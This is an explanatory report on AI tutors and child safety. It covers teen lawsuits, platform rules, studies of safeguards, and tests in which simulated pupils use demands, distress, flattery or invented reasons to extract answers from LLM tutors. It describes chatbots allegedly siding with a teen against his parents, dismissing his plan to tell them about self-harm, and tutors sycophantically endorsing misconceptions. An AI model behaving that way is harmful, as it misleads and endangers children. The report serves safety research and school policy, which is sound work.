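OpenAI's rules for teenagers protect only the users it identifies as teenagers. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, and until late 2025 the company relied largely on the age users gave at sign-up. It then began introducing age prediction, using a model to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. OpenAI promised to apply the under-18 version whenever it was unsure and to let adults prove their age.

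That approach is right because an adult mistaken for a teenager loses some features until they verify their age, while a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult loses every protection and has no reason to complain. Neither the announcement nor O'Leary's later statement gives an error rate, so the number of teenagers mistaken for adults is unknown. A school doesn't need to guess its pupils' ages, because it already knows them and can pass an age band to the tutor. But it can't use OpenAI's principles for a 12-year-old, because they start at 13.

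By August 2026 OpenAI was placing anyone who gave an age from 13 to 17, or whom its system estimated to be a minor, into a version called ChatGPT for Teens. O'Leary says users can't turn off its protections. The teen version includes quizzes and a study mode that guides pupils through problems step by step, which makes ChatGPT more like a digital tutor. It also remembers earlier conversations. O'Leary defends this partly on safety grounds, saying the context helps the system recognise worrying patterns.

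The Raines list memory among the features that they say made their son dependent. Memory could both encourage dependence and help protect a pupil, since software can use the same stored notes to generate replies like "I've seen it all" and to detect that a pupil's messages have become darker since January. A developer could separate these uses by letting the safety system read the full history while the tutor's replies draw only on notes about the schoolwork. That would keep most of the safety benefit and remove some of the apparent intimacy. But the system would then hold more information about the pupil than its replies reveal, so the pupil would need an honest explanation.

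In 2025 OpenAI also announced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, adjust the rules for the model's behaviour, and switch off memory and chat history. Parents can also be notified in high-risk situations, and users get reminders to take a break during long sessions. These parental controls depend on a parent setting up the link, and the teenagers with the least support at home are presumably the least likely to have a parent who does.

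A more recent lawsuit raises the question of whether these changes work. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a boy who had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026, when he was about to read Marcus Aurelius, he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT led him from Stoicism to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, although it had information that he was 15. They say that at about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. He died on 22 April.

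Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit in October, and its allegations are untested and come from one side. It is also unclear from the reported account whether Mathias's parents had linked their account to his, and a notification might have depended on that link. But he died four months after OpenAI published its under-18 principles, and age prediction would not have helped if the system already had his age. The alleged drift also looks different from Adam's. Mathias was apparently reading philosophy, so a filter that looked for affection or loneliness could have missed it.

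### Meta's narrower rules

Meta also changed its rules for minors in 2025. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the first measures, which Meta called temporary. Meta said it would train its models to avoid conversations with minors that include sexual flirtation or describe self-harm, and would keep minors away from custom chatbots that users had designed for sexual role play. It also deleted passages from its internal standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children.

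Meta's measures mostly restrict the subjects a model may discuss with users under 18, whereas OpenAI's principles also restrict the relationship it may have with them. A ban on subjects is easier to build and check, but it would not have stopped the alleged reply about Adam's brother, which contains no flirtation or mention of self-harm. A model that avoids discussing self-harm also needs a better response than changing the subject when a child brings it up. Meta said further controls would follow, so these first rules may not reflect its current practice.

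### Tests of safeguards for young people

Published rules describe what a company intends. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites two tests of how chatbots and filters actually perform.

The first study tested companion chatbots on simulated adolescent crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. The chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and referred the supposed teenager to relevant support in only 10%. These results are a poor guide to ChatGPT for Teens or a school's maths tutor, which might do much better. But the simulated teenagers described their crises, which made the problem easier, and there is little reason to expect companion chatbots to do better with a child who only hints.

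The second test, from 2025, ran moderation systems on conversations between young people and generative AI. These systems scan messages for risky content, and even the strongest missed about one risky interaction in three.

The filter's misses aren't independent. A filter that misses a risk because of one teenager's slang, irony or second language will probably miss it again the next evening, so some children would go undetected for months while others set off an alert every time. If misses were independent, a one-in-three miss rate might be tolerable for a problem that builds up slowly, because the chance of missing five risky interactions in a row would be about 0.4%. The miss rate also means little without the rate of false alarms.

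In their own study, from October 2026, Saha and colleagues examined how much anyone had done about such risks. They searched eight computing conferences and publication series, screened 735 records and kept 100 studies from 2019 to 2026 that dealt with people under 18 and AI. For each risk in these studies, they recorded whether anyone had suggested a countermeasure, whether anyone had designed or built it, and whether anyone had evaluated it.

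For most risks, researchers had only suggested countermeasures. They had built few of them and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. For example, researchers might find that a filter correctly labels 90% of test messages without checking whether children were better off.

Seventy-one of the review's 100 studies come from one conference on human-computer interaction, and the reviewers' search didn't cover medical, psychological or educational journals, where a trial of a safeguard might well appear. The review also leaves out tests that companies haven't published. One researcher did most of the screening and coding and consulted a colleague on borderline cases. So the review can show that good evaluations are scarce in the field that designs many of these systems, but not that none exist.

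In some of the studies, pupils began to direct questions to AI instead of their classmates, and quieter pupils asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. A quiet pupil who stops asking questions looks much like one who has understood the lesson, so the teacher may be slow to notice the change despite being best placed to see it.

OpenAI's announcements have the same gap as the research. They describe principles, controls and reminders but give no figures on whether these make teenagers safer. The useful figures would be how many teenagers who confided something serious then spoke to an adult, how long they took to do so, and how many alerts reached a parent or teacher who acted on them. A school could collect most of these for its own tutor within a year.

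## The chatbot that took a teenager's side against his parents

Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT belittled the brother he felt close to, and a Texas mother alleges that Character.AI chatbots turned her son against his parents. The boy, called J.F. in court papers, is autistic and was 17 when she sued in December 2024. When he complained to the chatbots about limits on his screen time, they allegedly agreed with him and then went much further.

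The mother's account comes from the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). She and her husband banned social media, allowed two hours of free screen time a day and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+ until July 2024, so J.F. was able to download it without their permission in about April 2023, when he was 15.

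Soon afterwards, his mother says, he almost stopped talking, lost 20 pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He raged at his parents over rules he used to accept. In September she searched his texts, emails and notes and found no explanation. She discovered the app in November only because J.F. had tried to persuade a younger sibling to download it and sent a screenshot of a chatbot's negative message about their parents.

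### What the chatbots allegedly told him

J.F. wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree". One character corrected him, saying they were "way too protective" and wouldn't let him grow up. Another called it "awful" that they took his phone away at night. When his mother forgot to buy a pencil sharpener she had promised him, a character called Astolfo suggested that his parents were trying to kill his hobbies, and that this would fit their "pattern of ignoring and neglect".

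The most widely reported message was also about screen time. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) quotes a character as writing that it was sometimes "not surprised" to see news such as "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse". The character added, "I just have no hope for your parents." J.F.'s mother calls this encouragement to murder. The message doesn't tell him to do anything, but it makes killing sound understandable and compares a limit on screen time to ten years of abuse.

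Another alleged exchange matters more for the design of a tutor. J.F. had begun to hurt himself, and he told a character he planned to show his parents the injuries so they could help. It replied that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and he answered, "You're right." A different character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline first. Whether he got a safe reply seems to have depended on which character he opened.

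The family's lawyers say they didn't edit the screenshots, but the screenshots show only a fraction of the chats, selected to support a lawsuit, so they can't show how often the characters disagreed with J.F. As in the Raine case, the timing doesn't prove what caused his decline.

No court ruled on whether the allegations were true. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle five families' cases in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. J.F.'s case was settled on 6 January 2026 for an undisclosed amount, according to a commentary in The Contrarian. Judges still had to approve the agreements at that point, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

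### What J.F. gained from an ally

In the exchanges his mother describes, J.F. mostly complains and doesn't ask anyone to take his side. But he seems to have wanted someone to tell him his grievance was justified and to side with him in the quarrel. The chatbot's words "way too protective" did both.

A chatbot that takes a child's side gives the child leverage over other people. J.F. allegedly used a chatbot's words to recruit his sibling. He also threatened to report his parents to the police or child protection services. His mother alleges that the chatbots had convinced him the two-hour limit was serious child abuse.

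A school's maths tutor could be an even more useful ally than a cartoon character. Suppose the 12-year-old from the earlier examples writes, "Mum takes my tablet at eight. That's bad for my learning, isn't it?" If the tutor agrees, the pupil can show the message to the mother, who may reasonably think the school is criticising her. The tutor has no information about how the pupil slept last night or why the mother made the rule.

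### How agreement escalates a quarrel

A chatbot can end up attacking a parent without being told to. Models tend to be sycophantic, but just repeating "they're overprotective to a degree" would be dull, so a livelier reply adds something, usually in the same direction. The stronger wording then becomes part of the conversation. The next complaint starts from "way too protective", and the next sympathetic reply is likely to go further. J.F.'s lawyers blame design choices that put too much weight on what users prefer. That fits the exchanges, though only the company's records could confirm it.

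The chatbot also gets only the pupil's side, and only on bad days. Suppose a pupil quarrels with a parent on 6 evenings out of 30 and writes about home only on those six. The quarrels happened on 20% of the evenings, but they are all the chatbot has about home. A forgotten sharpener then looks like part of a pattern. This may also help explain why the character replied that J.F.'s parents didn't sound like people who would care, since most of its information about them presumably came from his complaints. If the chatbot saves a note that "mum is controlling", the same one-sided picture could affect later sessions.

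A persona also puts pressure on a chatbot to reply in character. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that Character.AI has more than 10 million characters created by users. One called "Bully Xiao" allegedly insulted J.F.'s mother and criticised him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention, and both replies suit a bully. Other characters told him they adored him, and it would have seemed out of character for a devoted friend to suddenly say that his mother had a point.

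*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatting to such a character with reading a novel. Both can move people who know the story isn't real. But a novel's text is fixed, whereas a user and a chatbot make up the story together, and the user can bring in facts from real life. J.F. brought in his parents, so when Astolfo described a forgotten errand as neglect, it added an invented detail to a story about his real mother. Character.AI warns users that everything its characters say is made up, but this doesn't help a boy work out which of his new beliefs about his mother to give up.

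Voinea and colleagues hold companies morally responsible for foreseeable harm from their chatbots, even if the companies can't control every reply. Their reason is that companies choose a chatbot's initial personality, can put subjects off limits, and can monitor and change the chatbot after release. A tutor's supplier has the same powers. For example, it could make the tutor drop any role, such as a pirate or a Roman soldier, as soon as a pupil starts to talk about a real relative or about being hurt.

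### When the parent is the danger

Some parents mistreat their children, which is a reason for schools not to respond to J.F.'s case by making their tutors always support parents. A mistreated child may start with the same complaint as a child who is cross about bedtime. "They take my phone every night" could describe a sensible rule, or a parent who is cutting a child off from help. J.F. told one character that his parents didn't know about the chat and would probably take his phone, or do nothing, if they found out. Nothing in the allegations suggests that he had reason to fear them, but the character had no way to check whether he did.

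A school could choose among three policies:

| Policy | A quarrel about screen time | A disclosure of abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side with the child | The tutor confirms a grievance after hearing one side | The child feels believed, but nobody who can help finds out |
| Side with the parent | The tutor defends a rule without knowing the reason for it | The tutor tells the child to obey the person who is hurting them |
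| Stay neutral and bring in a responsible adult | The tutor leaves the decision to the family and suggests a calm talk with the parent | The tutor takes the child seriously and alerts the safeguarding lead |

Siding with the child doesn't help even when the child is right. If J.F.'s parents had been abusive, a message that there was no hope for them would still have left him living with them. A child who discloses abuse needs to hear that telling someone was the right thing to do, and the tutor can say so without deciding what happened.

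Siding with the parent does much more harm when a child has described a beating than when a pupil has complained about bedtime. A mistaken lecture will annoy the pupil, but it may stop the child from ever telling anyone again.

The tutor should be neutral about who is right in a family argument, but not about whether the child should be safe. "There are two sides to every story" is a fair reply to a child complaining about a tablet, but it would be a terrible reply to one who has just said that a parent hit them. The tutor should send a report like that to the safeguarding lead. In an ordinary quarrel, the responsible adult is usually the parent, and sending every grumble to the safeguarding lead would make the serious reports harder to spot.

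Often the tutor won't know which case it is dealing with. It could then reply along these lines, though nobody has tested this wording with children:

> "That sounds frustrating. I've only heard your side, so I can't judge the rule. Is it just about the tablet, or is something at home making you feel unsafe? If you feel unsafe there, I'll need to tell Ms Khan, who looks after pupils' safety."

The first two sentences acknowledge the complaint without confirming it. The question gives a frightened child a chance to speak, and the last sentence tells the child, before they answer, who will hear what they say. This follows the rule that teachers mustn't promise secrecy. Some children will stop talking at that point, which is a serious drawback, but a child who found out afterwards would have been tricked into telling. If the child does describe abuse, the tutor should leave questions about the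 details to a trained person, because its own questions could suggest answers to the child.

### Choosing which adult to tell

An automatic alert to parents can be dangerous when a child tells a tutor about abuse at home, even though many parents would expect one for anything serious. Suppose a girl writes one evening that her stepfather hits her, and the system immediately messages the parent's phone. He may own the phone or read it over her mother's shoulder, and would then know what she said before anyone outside the home does. He could punish her, take away her device or pressure her to say she made it up, and she may deny everything when a teacher asks the next morning.

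Alerting the other parent doesn't solve this, because the software can't determine which adult is safe. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's parental alerts if a disclosure of abuse triggered one. A school's tutor should send disclosures about anyone at home to the safeguarding lead, who can decide with other professionals whether, when and how to tell a parent. The school also needs someone on duty in the evening. If it can't provide that, the tutor should at least tell a child in immediate danger how to reach the emergency services.

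But a rule never to involve parents would have failed J.F. He had apparently decided to show his injuries to his parents, and by his mother's account they had already taken him to a psychologist and other therapists. When a child has chosen an adult to tell and nothing suggests that adult is a danger to the child, the tutor should support the choice. It could help the child work out what to say first, and still alert the school in case the conversation never happens.

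Parents can also learn a tutor's name and how many hours their child spends on it without reading what the child writes about them. J.F.'s parents searched for months without knowing that the app was on his phone. With those two facts, they might have asked about it much sooner.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). The company planned a separate service in which teenagers could make videos, stories and streams with characters. Minors could still generate images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

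Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the company's enforcement of age limits as weak and says young people still gain access, though it calls the evidence anecdotal.

Others objected that ending the chats could hurt teenagers who had become attached. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, warned of possible self-harm or suicide and asked California to issue a public service announcement. A Character.AI spokesperson replied that the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, was phasing the chats out and had given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

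*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls the ban much needed but reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". A few comments can't show how many minors suffered or for how long, but J.F.'s case also suggests caution about sudden removal. When his mother took his phone in October 2023, he allegedly punched, kicked and bit her. He lost access to everything else on the phone too, so we can't attribute his reaction to losing the chatbots alone.

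Leaving the old chats readable may not have softened the loss much. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) counts the ban among the disruptions that users of AI companions have faced, and points out that people who still have access to a service can't necessarily continue a relationship on the same terms. A teenager could reread a character's affectionate messages but couldn't get new ones. This may have comforted some teenagers and led others to look for a different chatbot.

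Namvarpour and colleagues found that some young people proposed narrower limits. These users accepted the need for safeguards but objected to rules that treated sexual content as the only issue or removed emotional and creative uses altogether. One user left a platform after it asked for face verification because they feared being hacked or identified. Another told a chatbot that they were underage, but it kept using sexual language. Narrower limits would have allowed many harmless stories, but neither a filter for sexual content nor Meta's bans on subjects would have caught the remarks about J.F.'s parents.

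The ban didn't settle what would happen to minors' existing chats. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose chat transcripts in a sale. Ta Nea's *Character.AI* (2026) reported that the planned auction included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some users had described self-harm or suicidal thoughts to characters posing as psychologists. The attorneys general of 42 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to block the auction's terms, or at least to exclude minors' chats and other sensitive data.

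On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company didn't explain what would happen to the minors' chats. A school can avoid that uncertainty by requiring the supplier in its contract to delete pupils' chats if the business closes or changes hands. Safeguarding records should be exempt, and the school should keep those itself.

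## Pupils who press a tutor for the answer

J.F. seems to have wanted someone on his side, but the advantage pupils most often want from a tutor is probably the answer to a homework question. A pupil who gets it may be happy that evening, but will be worse off later, when they have to solve a similar problem alone.

### Gaming the system

Pupils got answers out of teaching software long before they could chat with it. The maths tutors of the early 2000s checked each step of a pupil's work and offered a series of hints, the last of which often gave the answer. Some pupils clicked through the hints until they reached it. Others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the software accepted a number. Baker, Corbett and colleagues called this "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), by which they meant getting answers and moving on by exploiting regularities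 in the software's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. The pupil uses a loophole but breaks no rule, so it isn't quite cheating.

One study covered 70 American pupils aged about 12 to 14 during two lessons on scatterplots. An observer watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, from the corner of an eye so the pupil wouldn't notice. Over 563 observations, pupils spent 3% of their time gaming the tutor and 11% chatting about other things, and about 24% of them gamed at least once. A later paper, *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, reports that 10% to 40% of pupils game, across several systems.

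Although the figure was only 3%, gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant link to final test scores. The correlation was −0.38, slightly stronger than the correlation between prior knowledge and those scores (0.32). The eight pupils who gamed most had also known very little at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 pupils who had started equally low and never gamed. Both groups had averaged 7% or 8% before the lessons. Afterwards the gamers averaged 44% and the others 68%.

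With only eight gamers, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Even if it is real, gaming may not have caused it, since a pupil who found scatterplots especially hard might both game and score badly. Baker and colleagues suggest that pupils may game the steps they find hardest, and so lose the practice they need most. Alternatively, they may care more about finishing than about learning. Boredom is a less likely explanation, because frequent gamers spent no more time than other pupils on chatting, staring into space and the like. They did talk more to the teacher and classmates about the work, perhaps to collect answers or because the teacher had noticed them and come over.

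Developers had already tried removing the last hint or making pupils wait before each new one. Baker and colleagues warned that this could start an arms race with pupils who gamed the system, while slowing everyone else, including the many weak pupils who used hints well.

### A plain chatbot and a restricted tutor in Turkey

A pupil using a chatbot can ask for the answer directly instead of clicking through hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when the chatbot gives it, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a scientific journal published in 2025. Their experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17) at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help.

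The researchers varied only what pupils could use during practice. Some classes had their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to help the pupil solve the problem. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the instructions were to ask for the pupil's own work first, give as little information as would help, and never provide the full solution. They also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

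| Average score | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Restricted tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The figures for the two chatbot groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% in relative terms and lowered exam scores by 17%. The restricted tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores.

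Pupils seem to have copied from the plain chatbot without reading much of what they copied. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered pupils' practice scores, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problem. Pupils who had studied the faulty reasoning would presumably have repeated it in the exam. Their most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer, which also suggests copying. Pupils using the restricted tutor wrote more messages, and over the sessions they increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

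The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from withholding the answer, because the restricted tutor also had the teachers' solutions and notes on mistakes. Its pupils also didn't learn measurably more than those with a textbook. Their exam scores were 0.4 percentage points lower, with a margin of roughly 2.5 points either way, so a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

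Pupils misjudged their own learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the restricted tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school therefore can't leave the choice of tutor to pupils and expect them to notice if they are learning less.

Easy access to AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates who used AI to learn a new topic scored 0.25 of a standard deviation higher on a test, and the gain was still there a week later. They spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Younger children may be less able to use AI that way. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* (2026) argues that primary pupils are likely to be worse at judging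 a chatbot's output because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. The paper didn't measure this, but its argument is a reason not to expect a 9-year-old to do better with a plain chatbot than the Turkish teenagers did.

### What happens when a pupil insists

An instruction to withhold the answer only works if the model follows it when a pupil pushes. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave model tutors 240 maths word problems with their solutions and told them not to reveal the answers. Simulated pupils then tried six ways to get the answers. They demanded the answer, expressed distress, gave deliberately wrong answers to provoke a correction, used flattery and trust, invented a reason for the tutor to tell, or reworded the request to sound reasonable.

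Invented reasons worked best, getting the answer in 74% of conversations on average. Distress worked least well but still got it in 47%. Flattery and trust got it in 85% of conversations with one tutor, which its developers had trained specifically to teach. That tutor gave away the answer about as often as the general model of the same size, though it took longer to do so.

These were mostly small, freely available models. GPT-5 was much better at withholding answers, though its hints sometimes revealed too much. A school that buys a cheap tutor may well get a small model, so it should ask the supplier which model the tutor uses.

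Zhao and colleagues also tested two defences. In the first, the tutor writes a short plan for guiding the pupil before it replies. In the second, another program checks each draft reply for the answer, and a third rewrites any draft that contains it. Against a simulated pupil specially trained to extract answers, the plan cut one mid-sized model's leaks from 70% of conversations to 3%, and the checker cut them to 4%. A smaller model improved much less, from 82% to 38% with the plan and 61% with the checker. The defences work less well when the model is poor at planning or at spotting leaks.

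Real pupils might be easier or harder to resist than simulated ones. Simulated pupils with no special training were told to get the answer from the tutor, but in up to three-quarters of their conversations they ended up solving the problem themselves. A real 12-year-old who wants to be finished is unlikely to do that.

A pupil can also get a tutor to call a wrong answer right. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, consider this sycophancy a safety problem because pupils trust a tutor and rarely check it. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 common misconceptions in six subjects and had a simulated pupil push back after the tutor's first reply. Both models then endorsed or blurred the mistake in about 14% of cases.

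The two models had different weak points, so a tutor that passes one kind of test may fail another. When the pupil begged to be spared a correction, GPT-5.2 gave way 18.1% of the time and Claude 8.9%. When the pupil defended the mistake with advanced terms from the wrong context, GPT-5.2 gave way 7.7% of the time and Claude 17.9%. Claims that the pupil's notes or teacher agreed worked about equally well on both models (16.8% and 15.3%).

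The 14% rate is probably too low. Two models judged the replies, and one of them, GPT-5.2, found no sycophancy in its own. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the disagreements themselves and nearly always took the stricter view. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned 10 of those verdicts. If the same proportion held for every reply both judges passed, the real rate would be about 23%, although 98 is a small sample. However, the misconceptions and the pupils were synthetic, and nobody measured whether a real pupil would have gone on believing the mistake.

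Pupils are also more likely to get the answer if they keep pressing. If a tutor had an independent 14% chance of giving way at each push, at least one of five pushes would succeed 53% of the time (1 − 0.86⁵). The pushes aren't independent, since a model tends to fail on particular misconceptions, but tutoring does seem to get worse in longer conversations. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), which tested tutoring in maths, physics and chemistry, reports that teaching failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer dialogues.

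A pupil can also sway a tutor without pressing it. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, rose by up to 15% when a student mentioned the correct answer and fell by up to about as much when the student mentioned a wrong one. A pupil who innocently asks "Is it 2?" is therefore more likely to be told that it is.

### Why refusing isn't enough

Zhao and colleagues measured only whether the tutor revealed the answer, and left the quality of its hints for later work. A tutor that replied "Have another go!" every time would get a perfect score, so these results don't show that developers should make tutors refuse more firmly.

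The test also treats a pupil's distress as an attack. That makes sense for measuring how often a tutor leaks answers, but training a children's tutor to do the same is dangerous. A pupil who says they're losing their mind over fractions may be exaggerating to get the answer, or may be close to tears, and the tutor can't tell which from the words. The restricted tutor in Turkey had an instruction not to discuss anything unrelated to the problem. This probably did no harm because a teacher was in the room, but at home the same instruction would make the tutor direct a frightened child back to the problem.

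A plea for the answer can come from several kinds of trouble:

- The pupil may be confused and not know how to say so. Another hint at the same level won't help, and the tutor should go back to an easier idea.
- The work may be due in ten minutes. The tutor can help the pupil choose which questions to attempt and write a short note to the teacher about the rest.
- The pupil may be afraid of what happens at home if the homework isn't done. Then the maths should wait while the tutor finds out whether the pupil is safe, and the school's safeguarding lead may need to know.

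In all three cases the tutor can withhold the answer and still respond to what is troubling the pupil. It shouldn't give the answer whenever a pupil expresses distress. If saying "I'm panicking" reliably produces the answer, pupils who aren't panicking will soon learn to say it, and those who are will be harder to notice.

Some of the usual responses to gaming ignore the reason for it. Digital Promise's *How to Recognize and Address Gaming the System* lists three that Baker describes: alerting the teacher, giving pupils who game more work, and explaining to pupils why gaming harms their learning. Alerting the teacher is sensible if the teacher starts with a question rather than a punishment. Extra work might suit a pupil who was coasting, but it's the wrong response to one who gamed because it was late.

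The tutor could also ask, before the work begins, what the pupil wants from it. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), pupils picked their goals before chatting with a language model in a maths lesson. They could choose to understand the concepts, learn a procedure, solve particular problems or finish as soon as possible. The last option lets a pupil in a hurry say so without pleading, though a pupil who thinks a teacher will see the choice may not pick it.

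### One fractions problem, step by step

Graded help falls between giving the answer and refusing it. The tutor starts with very little help and adds more only after the pupil has tried to use it. Suppose the 12-year-old from the earlier examples has to work out 5/6 − 1/4.

| Step | What the tutor gives | What the pupil does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt | A request for a first try, or just a guess at whether the answer is more or less than 5/6 | Subtracts top from top and bottom from bottom, and gets 4/2 |
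| Hint | A question about size: 4/2 is 2, so could 2 be left after taking something away from 5/6? | Sees that 2 is too big, but doesn't know what to do instead |
| Partial step | Sixths and quarters are different sizes, but twelfths fit into both, and 5/6 is 10/12 | Tries to turn 1/4 into twelfths and writes 1/12 |
| Full solution | 1/4 is 3/12, because each quarter contains three twelfths, so 10/12 − 3/12 = 7/12 | Tries 4/5 − 1/2 alone |

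Many pupils would finish after the partial step and never need the last row. For those who do need it, the fresh problem shows whether they understood the solution or only copied it. Twelfths don't work for 4/5 − 1/2, so the pupil has to find a new common denominator to get 3/10.

The pupil in the table makes three real attempts, each responding to what came before. Typing 1/12, 2/12, 3/12 in four seconds would not count as real attempts. Speed is only a rough sign of effort, though, because a pupil may have been working on paper for ten minutes. The tutor should ask about that before deciding that the pupil has made no effort.

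If the pupil's first message is "just tell me", the tutor should ask for an attempt once. If the pupil pleads again, repeating the request is pointless, so the tutor should ask what is wrong. It might say, "I can help with any of these. Is it the maths, is it due soon, or are you worried about what happens if it isn't done?" Nobody has tested that wording with children. The tutor should ask what is wrong again if the partial step doesn't help, because a pupil who normally manages equivalent fractions and suddenly can't may have something else on their mind. Asking is also fairer than affect detection, since the pupil can correct a question more easily than a hidden guess.

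The Turkish tutor was never to give the full solution. That rule is easy to check, but it can leave a pupil stuck at the end of the evening with an error nobody has explained. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) warns that pupils may take unresolved errors as proof that they lack the ability. In the UK trial of LearnLM, the tutor's endless questions had a similar effect on pupils' patience. So the full solution after real effort seems better than none, though none of these studies compared the two directly. (England's standards for AI in schools set their own conditions for full solutions.)

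When a pupil presses for the answer, the tutor can give a worked solution but record the question as "solved with help". The pupil can still learn from the solution, and the teacher can see that the pupil had help. Pupils also have less reason to pretend to be stuck, because they don't get credit for solving the question themselves.

The tutor also shouldn't wait for pupils to ask for help. *Turning Errors into Successes* cites a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, in which students used it in only 17% of the sessions where they made errors. A pupil who gets 4/2 and moves on without asking needs the hint about size just as much as one who presses for the answer.

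### When the tutor presses the pupil

A developer who wants fewer pleas for answers may be tempted to make the tutor's approval depend on effort. "You'd make me so proud if you finished this one" would probably keep many 12-year-olds working for another ten minutes, and "I'm a bit disappointed, I thought you'd try harder" might keep them working even longer. Both would work best on a child who wants the tutor's affection, like the pupil who wrote "Nobody explains it like you".

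Developers have already built a mild version of this, an on-screen character called Scooter the Tutor, which displayed emotions that depended on whether the software classified a pupil as gaming the system. The software can misclassify a child who is honestly struggling, who then sees a disapproving face. An adult might ignore that, but a child who already suspects they're bad at maths may well take it as confirmation.

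A tutor that shows disappointment also gets less reliable information from pupils. Graded help depends on the pupil showing a wrong attempt, such as 4/2. If mistakes upset the tutor, or appear to, the pupil's safest option is to find the right answer elsewhere and type it in. The pressure meant to stop children from hunting for answers would then give them a new reason to do it. England's standards rule out using guilt to motivate pupils, and this effect is a practical argument for the same rule.

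A score can have a similar effect without mentioning feelings. Baker and colleagues suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, and admitted that it would reward pupils for trying or for "persuading the software" that they were trying. For example, a pupil could learn to wait twenty seconds between guesses. The meter would be safer as a private prompt for the teacher to go over and ask how the pupil is doing.

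The tutor can still encourage effort by talking about the work. It can say "You spotted that 2 was too big", which is true and shows the pupil which habit to repeat. If Friday's test has a similar question, the tutor can mention it as an honest reason to continue. A supplier can check for emotional pressure by comparing how the tutor ends a session when the pupil has finished ten questions and when the pupil has stopped after three. The comments on the maths should differ, but the goodbyes should be equally friendly.

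## England's safety standards for AI in schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) is official guidance that sets product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges in England. As updated on 19 January 2026, the standards rule out using guilt to keep pupils working, along with many other behaviours that a child might prompt in a tutor. They cover how a tutor may talk about itself, what it may remember, when it has to stop and whom it should alert. No other official rules seem to deal with a pupil's attachment to a school tutor in as much detail.

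### Who has to follow the standards

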